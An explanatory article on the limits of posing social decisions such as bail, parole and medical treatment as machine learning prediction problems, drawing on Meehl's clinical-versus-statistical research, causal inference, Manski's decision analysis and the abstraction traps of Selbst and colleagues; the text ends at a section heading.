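# Limits of posing social tasks as prediction problems in machine learning

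## What does it mean to pose a social task as prediction?

In machine learning, a prediction problem is the task of estimating an unknown fact about a case from recorded facts. Courts, welfare offices, schools, hospitals and employers now pose many of their judgements about people this way. A court wants to know whether a defendant will return for trial, a school which pupils will drop out, and a lender which borrowers will repay. A program finds patterns in thousands of old cases and uses them to estimate the answer for a new one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of 2019, over 60 percent of the US population lived in jurisdictions that used such tools for decisions about defendants.

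People used past records to predict social outcomes long before machine learning. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used parish records from Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, then used those odds to price annuities. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) conclude that "prediction requires no physics", meaning that unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past ones, whether or not anybody knows why. Psychologists have compared statistical rules with expert judgement since Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s. Halley could price an annuity without knowing how to make the people of Breslau live longer, and much of the dispute over predictive tools in public life starts from this gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it.

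### From a judge's goal to a score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the person without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set a bail amount, or keep them in jail until trial. The law presumes the defendant innocent, and the Supreme Court has held that liberty before trial is the norm and detention a limited exception, as cited by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a project that publishes guidance for courts. Many judges also see the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a statistical tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed. Problem formulation is the process of turning the judge's practical goal into a task with inputs, an outcome, a measure of success and a use.

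APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives the goal as getting as many people as possible to court while keeping the community as safe and well as possible. Safety in this sense is a construct, something an institution cares about but usually cannot observe directly. Court files record missed hearings and new arrests but not danger, so the designers chose three recorded events as target variables, the outcomes they built the tool to predict: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest on a violent charge. An arrest here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a crime, and *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model may forecast arrests well without forecasting crimes well.

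Features are the recorded facts that the model may use. The R Street Institute (2023) lists the nine that the PSA uses: age at the current arrest; whether the current offence is violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes; failures to appear in court in the past two years; older failures to appear; and any earlier sentence to incarceration. None concerns the defendant's job, home or family. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts also use before trial, includes information about all three.

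Training data are past cases with both features and outcomes on record. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's training data covered about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, while Wang and colleagues give 1.5 million. Under either count, outcomes are missing for defendants whom judges kept in jail, since they had no chance to skip a hearing. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) stress in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that researchers see crime outcomes only for the people whom judges released.

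The designers used these cases to derive a model, a rule that turns the nine facts into scores. The *PSA Scoring App*, software that does the arithmetic for courts, produces a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another from 1 to 6 for new arrest, and sometimes a flag for violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works* recommends that each locality draw up its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that pairs scores with conditions, so the same score can lead to different treatment in two counties. The judge then weighs the scores with other information before deciding. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) states that the tool "does not replace judicial discretion". The final step is what happens to the person, such as whether they spend the night at home or in a cell and whether they attend their hearing. Machine learning in the narrow sense covers only the middle of this process, from features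 to score.

### Fitting and testing a model

Write X for the features and Y for the target variable, with Y = 1 if the defendant misses court and Y = 0 if not. Supervised prediction means finding, from many pairs of X and Y, a function f whose output f(X) comes close to Y in new cases. "Close" needs a loss function, which puts a number on each kind of mistake. Hardt and Recht define the risk of f as its average loss over the whole population:

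$$R(f) = E[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has data on the whole population. Designers therefore look for the f with the smallest average loss on the training cases and hope that it performs similarly on new ones. The theory that supports this hope assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training cases, an empirical assumption that may be false.

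The loss function contains a value judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a court treats an unflagged no-show as four times as bad as a false alarm and assigns no loss to correct predictions. The rule with the smallest average loss then flags everyone whose chance of missing court is at least 20 percent. If the court treats the two errors as equally bad, the cut-off rises to 50 percent, and people whose chance is between 20 and 50 percent are no longer flagged, even though the data and the probabilities are the same.

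Analysts test how well a model predicts new cases by using holdout data, which are cases kept out of training. For example, in *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to data on 65,395 surgical patients and tested it on another 32,695.

Several measures summarise such a test. If 20 of 100 released defendants will miss court, and a tool flags 25 people, 10 of them correctly, its precision is 10 out of 25, or 0.4, and its recall is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.44. AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) is the chance that a random person who misses court has a higher score than a random person who attends; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Wang and colleagues explain that a proposed score for allocating kidneys, which had an AUC of 0.68, would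 put a longer-lived patient behind a shorter-lived one 32 percent of the time. Calibration means that scores match frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 miss court. R-squared suits outcomes that are quantities, such as weeks of unemployment, and a value of 0.2 means that the model's total squared error is 20 percent lower than it would be from guessing the average for everybody.

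None of these numbers is enough on its own. A tool that gave all 100 defendants a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated for the group but would not distinguish between its members. Hardt and Recht compare two tools with the same AUC. If the false positive rate must stay below 10 percent, one identifies 80 percent of the true cases and the other only 50 percent.

### Describing, predicting, estimating an effect, deciding

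All of this concerns the world as it is. To describe what an action would change, statisticians use potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to a person with an intervention, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. For example, the intervention could be supervision, with the outcome equal to 1 if a defendant misses court and 0 otherwise. A defendant who would miss court without supervision but attend with it has Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, so supervision changes the outcome by −1. Nobody ever observes both values for the same person.

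In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) divide data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which includes estimating the effects of actions. In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) treat decision as a separate task with its own mathematics. The tasks differ in their estimand, the exact quantity the analyst wants to estimate.

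| Task | Question in the courtroom | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | What share of released defendants missed court last year? | $P(Y=1)$ among them |
| Predicting | How likely is a defendant with this record to miss court? | $E[Y \mid X]$ |
| Estimating an effect | How much would supervision change that likelihood? | $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X]$ |
| Deciding | Which rule for setting release conditions does the least harm? | the δ that minimises $E[L(\delta(X), S)]$ |

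In the last row, δ is a rule that assigns conditions to records, S stands for the facts that determine how each choice turns out, and L is the resulting loss.

These quantities can differ widely, as an example with two invented defendants shows. A has a 40 percent chance of missing court without supervision and a 38 percent chance with it. For B the figures are 25 and 10 percent. If the county has one supervision place and ranks people by risk, it gives the place to A and lowers A's risk by 2 percentage points. If it ranks them by the effect of supervision, it gives the place to B and lowers B's risk by 15 points. Now suppose that courts used to supervise a random half of all defendants like B. In the court records, 17.5 percent of these defendants miss court, so a model that fits the records perfectly will predict 17.5 percent for B, which is not B's risk either with or without supervision.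 Outcome models in medicine have the same property. *From algorithms to action* describes their output as the chance of an outcome if doctors go on treating patients as they always have. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) notes that when doctors use such a score to decide whom to treat, they implicitly read it as the risk without treatment.

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. Hernán and colleagues observe that an earlier hospital stay helps predict which heart failure patients will die, but this is no reason to stop admitting patients. Showing that a treatment works also differs from explaining how it works. A randomised trial can do the first while the mechanism remains unknown, so they think "explanation" is a misleading name for causal inference.

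Institutions still have a practical reason to prefer prediction. Once people have chosen and measured X and Y, an algorithm can do the rest without expert knowledge, and analysts can measure its accuracy in that population on holdout data. They can't check effects estimated from ordinary records this way, because the records show each person's outcome under the decision that was made but not under the alternative. They have to rely on causal assumptions, many of them unverifiable, or run a randomised experiment. The distinction disappears in systems with known rules, such as the board game Go, Hernán and colleagues' example, where a program can work out the position after any move. Nobody has such rules for how defendants respond to supervision, so the distinction still applies there.

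### Umbrellas and rain dances

If effects are much harder to estimate than risks, it matters how often decision-makers can do without estimates of effects. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that they quite often can. In their example, a policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dances cause rain. Another policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. This policymaker needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like the umbrella one prediction policy problems.

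The formal version takes one line. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome (rain), and π(D, Y) the payoff, a function that they assume the decision-maker knows. A small change in D changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi}{dD} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial D}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}$$

The term ∂π/∂D is the direct worth of the action. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂D is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂D = 0 because the dance has no direct worth, while for an umbrella, ∂Y/∂D = 0 because carrying one has no effect on rain.

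Their worked example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The operation costs about 15,000 dollars and recovery is painful and takes months, so it makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. They used 3,305 variables from insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month, which the operation itself may cause, to keep this an umbrella problem, in which the decision does not affect the predicted outcome. About 4 percent of all patients died in the window, compared with 43.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent. (The 43.5 percent comes from the article's table. The text gives 56 percent, which fits less well with the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.) In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent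 to lower-risk patients averted 10,512 futile procedures a year but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues reply that the model contains nothing about who gains most from a new joint. Patients with the same chance of dying differ in complications, speed of recovery, and the risk they would accept for a year with less pain. In terms of the formula, the objection is mainly that the payoff depends on much besides Y and that nobody knows the payoff, and less that surgery changes Y. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They looked at doctor's visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, all likely signs of benefit, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. This is somewhat reassuring about average benefit but doesn't address individual preferences. Wang and colleagues grant that their objection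 weakens if the plan is only to reallocate the riskiest 1 percent of operations.

Bail is also on the umbrella list, and there is a good argument for including it when the choice is between jail and plain release. Jail all but rules out a missed hearing or a new crime in the community, so Y(1), the outcome under detention, is close to 0 for everyone. The effect of detention is therefore roughly −Y(0), where Y(0) is the outcome under release. Predicting what the defendant would do if released is then enough to estimate that effect, at least for these outcomes and until the trial. The argument fails if the judge can also order supervised release because, as Liu and colleagues note, the effect of supervision on reoffending is unclear. Counties nonetheless use the same scores to decide on both detention and supervision.

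The other entries on the list are predicting which teachers will add most to their pupils' learning, how long a worker will stay unemployed, where to send health inspectors, which young people are at highest risk, and which borrowers are creditworthy. Wang and colleagues report that they have never met a problem in which one can find the best intervention without causal modelling, and they count entries from this list among those that clearly need it. The entries seem to differ in how much they need it. An inspector's visit does not create the dirt it uncovers, so choosing where to inspect is close to the umbrella decision. But a loan's terms affect whether the borrower can repay it, and a programme for young people at high risk does nothing for those who do not respond to it, however accurate the forecast. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction can be enough when a single action helps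 so much that differences in response hardly matter. Their example is cash support in Los Angeles for people likely to become homeless, provided the support really is that effective.

### What "predict Y from X" leaves unsaid

Both camps agree that the instruction to predict Y from X is incomplete. Sosa and Betancourt write that it does not specify the population, the time horizon, the interventions in force, the loss or the intended use. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), who are generally hopeful about predictive tools, write in the working-paper version of their bail study that the tools' value depends on a clear link between predictions and decisions and on stating which payoffs count.

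For the judge's tool, this means deciding whether Y records any arrest or only a violent one, whether a hearing missed because of a late bus counts the same as flight, and whether X includes only age and criminal record or also housing and work. Any forecast depends on a set of decisions, such as past practice, release without conditions or supervision for all, and the score alone does not show which. The purpose must also be chosen, since a sheriff short of jail beds, a prosecutor worried about the next crime and a defendant trying to get to court without losing a job could each want a different prediction from the same files.

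## When do statistical rules beat human judgement?

Once an institution has decided what to predict and why, it still has to choose whether an expert or a statistical rule makes the forecast. The best argument for using a rule comes from direct comparisons between rules and experts, which began almost a century ago with parole.

### From parole files to meta-analyses

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts from each man's file, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and simply counted the favourable ones. Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and proposed giving the board a summary sheet on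 each man. In his 1928 report he conceded that no forecast was certain for one person but thought the method "would apply to any considerable number of cases" (quoted in Prindle Institute's *An Algorithm Locked Me Up*).

Prison psychiatrists had made their own forecasts, with all 21 facts available to them. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives results for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Burgess's count. Their predictions of failure were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. Recht instead gives the count 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure, which would put it about level with the better psychiatrist on each. Grove and Meehl (1996), in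 *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, add that Burgess had three psychiatrists and 3,000 men, not the 1,000 men given by mistake in Meehl's book. All these accounts agree that the psychiatrists left some men in a doubtful category, while the count produced a forecast for everybody.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counted, that compared statistical forecasts with clinicians' forecasts. In all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as accurate or more so. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. In one typical study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared forecasts of first-term grades for 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude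 score into an equation fitted to earlier students. The counsellors had both numbers, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. For men, the counsellors' forecasts correlated at 0.35 with actual grades, and the equation's at 0.45. For women, the figures were 0.69 and 0.70.

In another study, of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly classified 90 percent of the 56 patients who went into remission, while psychiatrists correctly classified 52 percent. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, so the scale replaced only the last step of their work, combining those impressions into a forecast. Meehl described other skilled case readers who also had trouble with this step. A crude index built from their ratings of individual factors correlated 0.52 with the outcomes of 47 new cases, but when the readers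 made overall forecasts from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another.

In 1954 Meehl was still cautious. Nearly all the studies concerned success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their equations on the same people whose data they had used to fit them.

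The later evidence is much broader. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that it covered 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, and that a study favoured one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent. (Recht puts this threshold at about five points.) By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the clinician. Other ways of analysing the data lowered the share of clear wins for the formula from 47 percent to as little as 33. Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and less in none. Their experience and training made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured them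 had nothing obvious in common.

Recht also summarises a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Statistical methods did better in 52 percent of its 48 predictions, clinical judgement did better in 10 percent, and the two were comparable in 38 percent. Ties are therefore common in both reviews. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in those cases because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

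### The conditions of the contest

Recht sets out the conditions under which Meehl expected a formula to do at least as well as a clinician. The question, such as whether a parolee will reoffend, must have a small number of possible answers. Meehl thought clinical skill indispensable for open-ended questions, and he did not think formulas could replace clinicians in general. The facts must form a fixed record that a machine can read, though they can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. The person and the rule must have the same data, and whoever compares them must score both by average success over many cases.

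The rule must also be actuarial, meaning it is based on how often things happened in the past. A tax office that grants a credit to everyone below a fixed income follows a mechanical rule, but not an actuarial one.

Scoring by averages has always drawn the most resistance. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport considered a group of delinquents of whom 80 percent reoffend. He denied that each member therefore has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, since anyone who knew all the causes in one boy's life could predict with near certainty whether he would reoffend. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if every patient were unique in this sense, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once, with either a revolver holding one bullet or one holding five. Anyone who wants to live would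 choose the revolver with one bullet, even though there is no series of games to average over.

These replies make a good case that frequencies are a sensible guide to a single person when nobody knows anything better, but they don't settle which frequencies to use. A defendant belongs to many groups (men, people aged 23, people with one earlier conviction), each with its own rate, and Grove and Meehl accept that this is a real problem.

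### Why the best forecast is a group rate

Recht argues that under Meehl's conditions the formula wins almost by definition. Suppose there are N people. Person i receives a forecast $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and then has an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0. A loss function S(p, y), chosen in advance, sets the penalty, and the forecaster's overall score is the average penalty, so lower is better:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

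Now sort the people into groups with identical records x. Under Meehl's rules, everyone in a group must receive the same forecast, p(x). Let $n_x$ be the number of people in the group and $q_x$ the share of them whose outcome is 1. The same average then becomes

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[\,q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

Each group has its own bracket, so the forecaster minimizes the total by minimizing each bracket separately. Apart from the forecast, a bracket contains only the loss function and $q_x$, so for a given loss function, the best forecast for a person depends only on the outcome rate among people with the same record.

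The Brier score, a common choice, sets the penalty at (p − y)². Take 100 defendants with identical records, 30 of whom will miss court. If all of them receive the forecast p, the average penalty is

$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2 = (p-0.3)^2 + 0.21$$

The Brier score is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecast for everybody is p = 0.3, the group's own rate. A forecast of 0 for everybody scores 0.30, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. A judge who gives half the defendants 0.1 and the other half 0.5, depending on mood, also scores 0.25. These forecasts average 0.3, so the score is worse only because the judge is inconsistent.

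Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people have agreed on how to score forecasts, the scoring rule determines the best way to make them. If the score were instead the share of correct yes-or-no answers, the best policy would be to predict that all 100 defendants will attend. If an unflagged no-show counted as four times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy would be to flag all 100.

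Meehl's result is an empirical finding and does not follow simply from scoring forecasts by averages. The derivation identifies the best forecast in hindsight, when the rates are known, whereas a real rule has to estimate them from old cases. Burgess had only 3,000 men, too few to look up a rate for every possible record, since 21 yes-or-no facts would allow more than two million. He instead treated all men with the same total as alike, a crude assumption that no theorem supports. Experienced psychiatrists might well have come closer to the true rates, but they and most other experts did not.

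The advantage of statistical rules also doesn't seem to depend on sophisticated mathematics. Weighted equations did best in the meta-analysis, but Grove and Meehl cite a body of work in which equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well. In a study whose abstract MindBlog (2018) reprints, Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula with two features was nearly as good as COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use, which has 137 features. But they also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did, so a court cannot assume that any particular product will outperform people.

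The algebra no longer applies when a person knows something the record leaves out. Suppose the 100 defendants are 50 people with a 10 percent risk and 50 with a 50 percent risk, and a judge can tell the two groups apart in the courtroom. The judge's forecasts then score 0.17, better than any rule limited to the file can achieve. Meehl allowed for such cases, as when a broken leg keeps a regular filmgoer at home, but he wanted someone to check how often the expert's exceptions proved correct. Clinicians in most of the studies had extra information and still rarely outperformed the rules, so it is reasonable to ask for that check before trusting an expert's sense that a case is special.

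Meehl's conditions therefore limit his result but don't make it trivial. The future must also resemble the past, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within a few years. He worries more that institutions can create Meehl's conditions artificially by reducing an open-ended judgement to a multiple-choice question that a machine can answer.

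### Judges against an algorithm

Bail decisions fit the conditions fairly well. In 2018, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied them using the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, far more cases than Burgess had. They trained a model to use age, current charge and criminal history to predict whether a released defendant would miss court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

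Jailed defendants have no outcome on record, which makes it hard to compare the model with the judges. The researchers got around this by relying on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges released many more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model pick the riskiest of them for jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then use observed outcomes to compare missed hearings among the defendants the model left free with those under the stricter judges.

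They also simulated a policy for the whole city, which required them to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the city had jailed the same number of people but chosen them by predicted risk, missed hearings would have fallen by up to 24.7 percent. Or it could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed hearings. Judges had released almost half of the defendants in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed court. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges, and its choices were better than the judges' own. Much of what moved the judges away from their usual practice was therefore noise, as in the earlier example of a judge whose forecasts vary with mood.

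The simulation assumes that the algorithm decides, whereas judges usually see a score and can ignore it. Many professionals like this arrangement because it appears to combine both methods. Grove and Meehl object that it only postpones the choice between them. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to decide which prediction to follow.

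In an early study described in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students. Counsellors who knew a formula's forecast but made the final forecast themselves tended to be less accurate than the formula, although this result was only of borderline significance. Seeing the formula's forecast did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

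Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's 2023 working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking events. Unlimited discretion would keep the other judges' mistakes, but a ban on overrides would also lose the better decisions of this 10 percent. To tell the two groups apart, a court has to track how each judge's overrides turn out.

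### From forecasts to choices

The economist Charles Manski has a different objection, which would stand even if every forecast in these studies were as accurate as reported. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that psychologists compared assessments of risk, whereas a good treatment choice also depends on what the patient stands to gain or lose. Suppose a doctor can either monitor a patient (A) or treat aggressively (B), and that treatment makes the disease milder but does not prevent it. Let u(y, t) be the patient's welfare under option t, with y = 1 if the disease develops and y = 0 if not. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above

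$$p^* = \frac{u(0,A)-u(0,B)}{[u(0,A)-u(0,B)] + [u(1,B)-u(1,A)]}$$

The risk above which treatment is worthwhile equals the harm of treating someone who would have stayed healthy, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating someone who falls ill. If the harm is 1 and the benefit 4, the threshold is 20 percent. For a patient who dreads the side effects and puts the harm at 4, with the same benefit, the threshold is 50 percent. If both patients have a 30 percent risk, the first should have the treatment and the second should not, and a doctor could not learn this from a more accurate estimate of their risk.

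Predictions can also become more accurate without improving any decision. Suppose patients should be treated when their risk exceeds 20 percent. A doctor who estimates a 60 percent risk at 90 percent still makes the right decision, while a tool that estimates a 22 percent risk at 18 percent leads to the wrong one despite its much smaller error. For this reason Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, rejects both mean squared error and AUC as guides to treatment. He recommends measuring regret, the welfare that a patient loses compared with the best available choice. He accepts, though, that a small squared error suggests little harm. In the example, the tool's mistake leads to a loss of only 0.1 units of welfare, because the two options are almost equally good at 22 percent, while failing to treat the patient with a 60 percent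 risk would lead to a loss of 2 units.

Many of the older studies cannot be rescored in this way because they recorded only yes-or-no forecasts. If a doctor considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, a "no" means only that the doctor thought the probability was at most one half. It does not show whether the estimate was above or below a 20 percent threshold. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* attributes differences between doctors and diagnostic rules largely to different thresholds. It concludes that the better method for a given condition depends on the benefits of true positives and the harms of false positives.

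Manski and Sheshinski's main example is breast cancer. One American guideline recommends routine monitoring for women whose five-year risk, calculated by a tool from eight facts, is below 1.7 percent. Those facts include the number of close relatives who have had the disease, but not how old they were when they had it. A doctor who knows those ages may choose better than the guideline, or may misinterpret them and choose worse. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that the psychological research cannot settle whether doctors should have to follow such guidelines.

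Grove and Meehl considered a related complaint, that clinicians want to change what happens to people and not just predict it. They answered that anyone who picks an intervention is already relying on a prediction about what it will do. This is true, but the choice requires a forecast for each option, and the electroshock scale predicted only how patients would fare with the treatment, not without it.

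The bail study comes closer to what Manski asks for, since it compares whom the judges and the algorithm would jail and how many hearings defendants would then miss. But it measures the harm of detention by the number of people jailed, so it counts a defendant who would lose a job after a week in jail the same as one who would not.

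## What are the five abstraction traps?

Every model leaves something out, as the bail study left out the jobs and families that jail disrupts. In computer science, abstraction means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignoring the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that designers who do this with social tasks often leave out the things that determine whether the result is fair. They call five common forms of this mistake abstraction traps.

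"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticises fair machine learning, a research field that tries to build fairness into algorithms. Two of its five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write one of the papers it criticises. For remedies, it draws on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other.

### Three frames

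Selbst and colleagues use "frame" to mean the boundary a designer draws around the system. The algorithmic frame contains only the model. The designer takes the features X and the target variable Y as given and asks how well the model predicts Y in new cases. They think nobody can define fairness inside this frame, because that requires further facts, such as which group each person belongs to.

In the data frame, designers also question X and Y themselves. They may ask whether the records disadvantage some groups, and may alter the training data or constrain the model to correct for this. Most work on fair machine learning uses this frame.

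The sociotechnical frame includes the people and institutions that use the model. In a bail court, the model produces a score, which the court uses in deciding whether a person goes home, owes bail or stays in jail. Selbst and colleagues judge fairness by what happens to that person. They conclude that fairness and justice are properties of whole systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that calling a tool fair on its own is a category error.

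In its weak form, this claim is that fair parts do not guarantee a fair whole. A machine learning course text, *Science and Technology Studies*, applies the same point to decisions that pass through several models, with the formula "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". The strong form, that a tool considered alone cannot be fair or unfair at all, is harder to accept. If a score exaggerated one group's risk, its designers would have good reason to fix it before they knew which judge would read it. Tests of the tool alone can find such faults, even if they can't certify that a court is fair.

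### The framing trap

Designers fall into the framing trap when they promise fairness for a system but model only part of it. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but overrides half of those for the second. The court then detains 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, although the tool recommended detention at the same rate for both. Selbst and colleagues argue that a vendor's promise to keep racial disparity below some limit doesn't cover the court's decisions unless the vendor has also modelled the judge, because judges follow scores unevenly.

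Selbst and colleagues' remedy is what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, which means planning for people and machines together. A mobile phone, for example, depends on masts, chargers, phone companies, regulators and standards bodies to make calls, even though it looks self-contained. Nobody can design for all of these at once, and Selbst and colleagues admit that trying to would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts of the system a claim about fairness covers.

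### The portability trap

The portability trap is reusing a tool in a new setting without asking whether it still fits. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages reuse by grouping problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so one software library can handle all three. Some fairness researchers have designed a "fair wrapper" to go around any classifier.

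The remedy draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers assumed different electrical connections and didn't consider how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for power. Akrich calls such built-in assumptions about users a script. Selbst and colleagues want designers to write their scripts down, so that anyone who borrows the code can see what it was for and where it may not work.

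When a risk score is used in a new setting, it may separate higher-risk from lower-risk people less accurately, or the same score may correspond to a different level of risk. Designers can measure both changes.

The COMPAS tool had some value in Broward County, Florida, but it was less accurate there than its developer's results would have led the county to expect. The developer, Northpointe, reported that the tool ranked a random pair of people correctly 68 percent of the time. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, tested it on Broward defendants and found a figure of 66.4 percent for the full ten-point score and 63.6 percent for the three risk categories. People in the high category were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people in the low one, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's study.

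The sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record software, warns staff about a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a much lower AUC of 0.63, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Different definitions of sepsis, and not only different patients, may explain some of the gap in AUC.

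The same risk score can mean different things in different places, even if the tool separates people equally well in each. Suppose a hypothetical tool flags half of the defendants who would be rearrested for a violent crime and 10 percent of everyone else. In a county where 10 percent of defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime, the tool would flag 50 out of every 1,000 defendants correctly and 90 wrongly, so 36 percent of those flagged would be rearrested. In a county where only 2 percent would be, it would flag 10 correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 9 percent of those flagged would be rearrested. A judge in the second county who relied on the first county's figures would overestimate a flagged defendant's risk about fourfold.

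The PSA is vulnerable to this trap because its designers fitted it to pooled cases from many jurisdictions, and rearrest rates in any one county may differ from the pooled rates. Local grids of release conditions address only part of the problem because the scoring is the same everywhere. A county has to check its own outcomes, as Bernalillo County did, to learn what a score of 4 means there.

The same label can also indicate different levels of risk for two groups in one place. In Broward, 61.2 percent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

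Technical researchers already study such changes under the names domain adaptation and transfer learning. Selbst and colleagues answer that these methods treat a new setting only as a new statistical relation between X and Y. Two courts could have identical data but different ideas of what a defendant is owed. The COMPAS and sepsis results are not evidence for or against that claim, but they give a hospital or court good reason to test a tool on its own cases before relying on it.

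### The formalism trap and the COMPAS dispute

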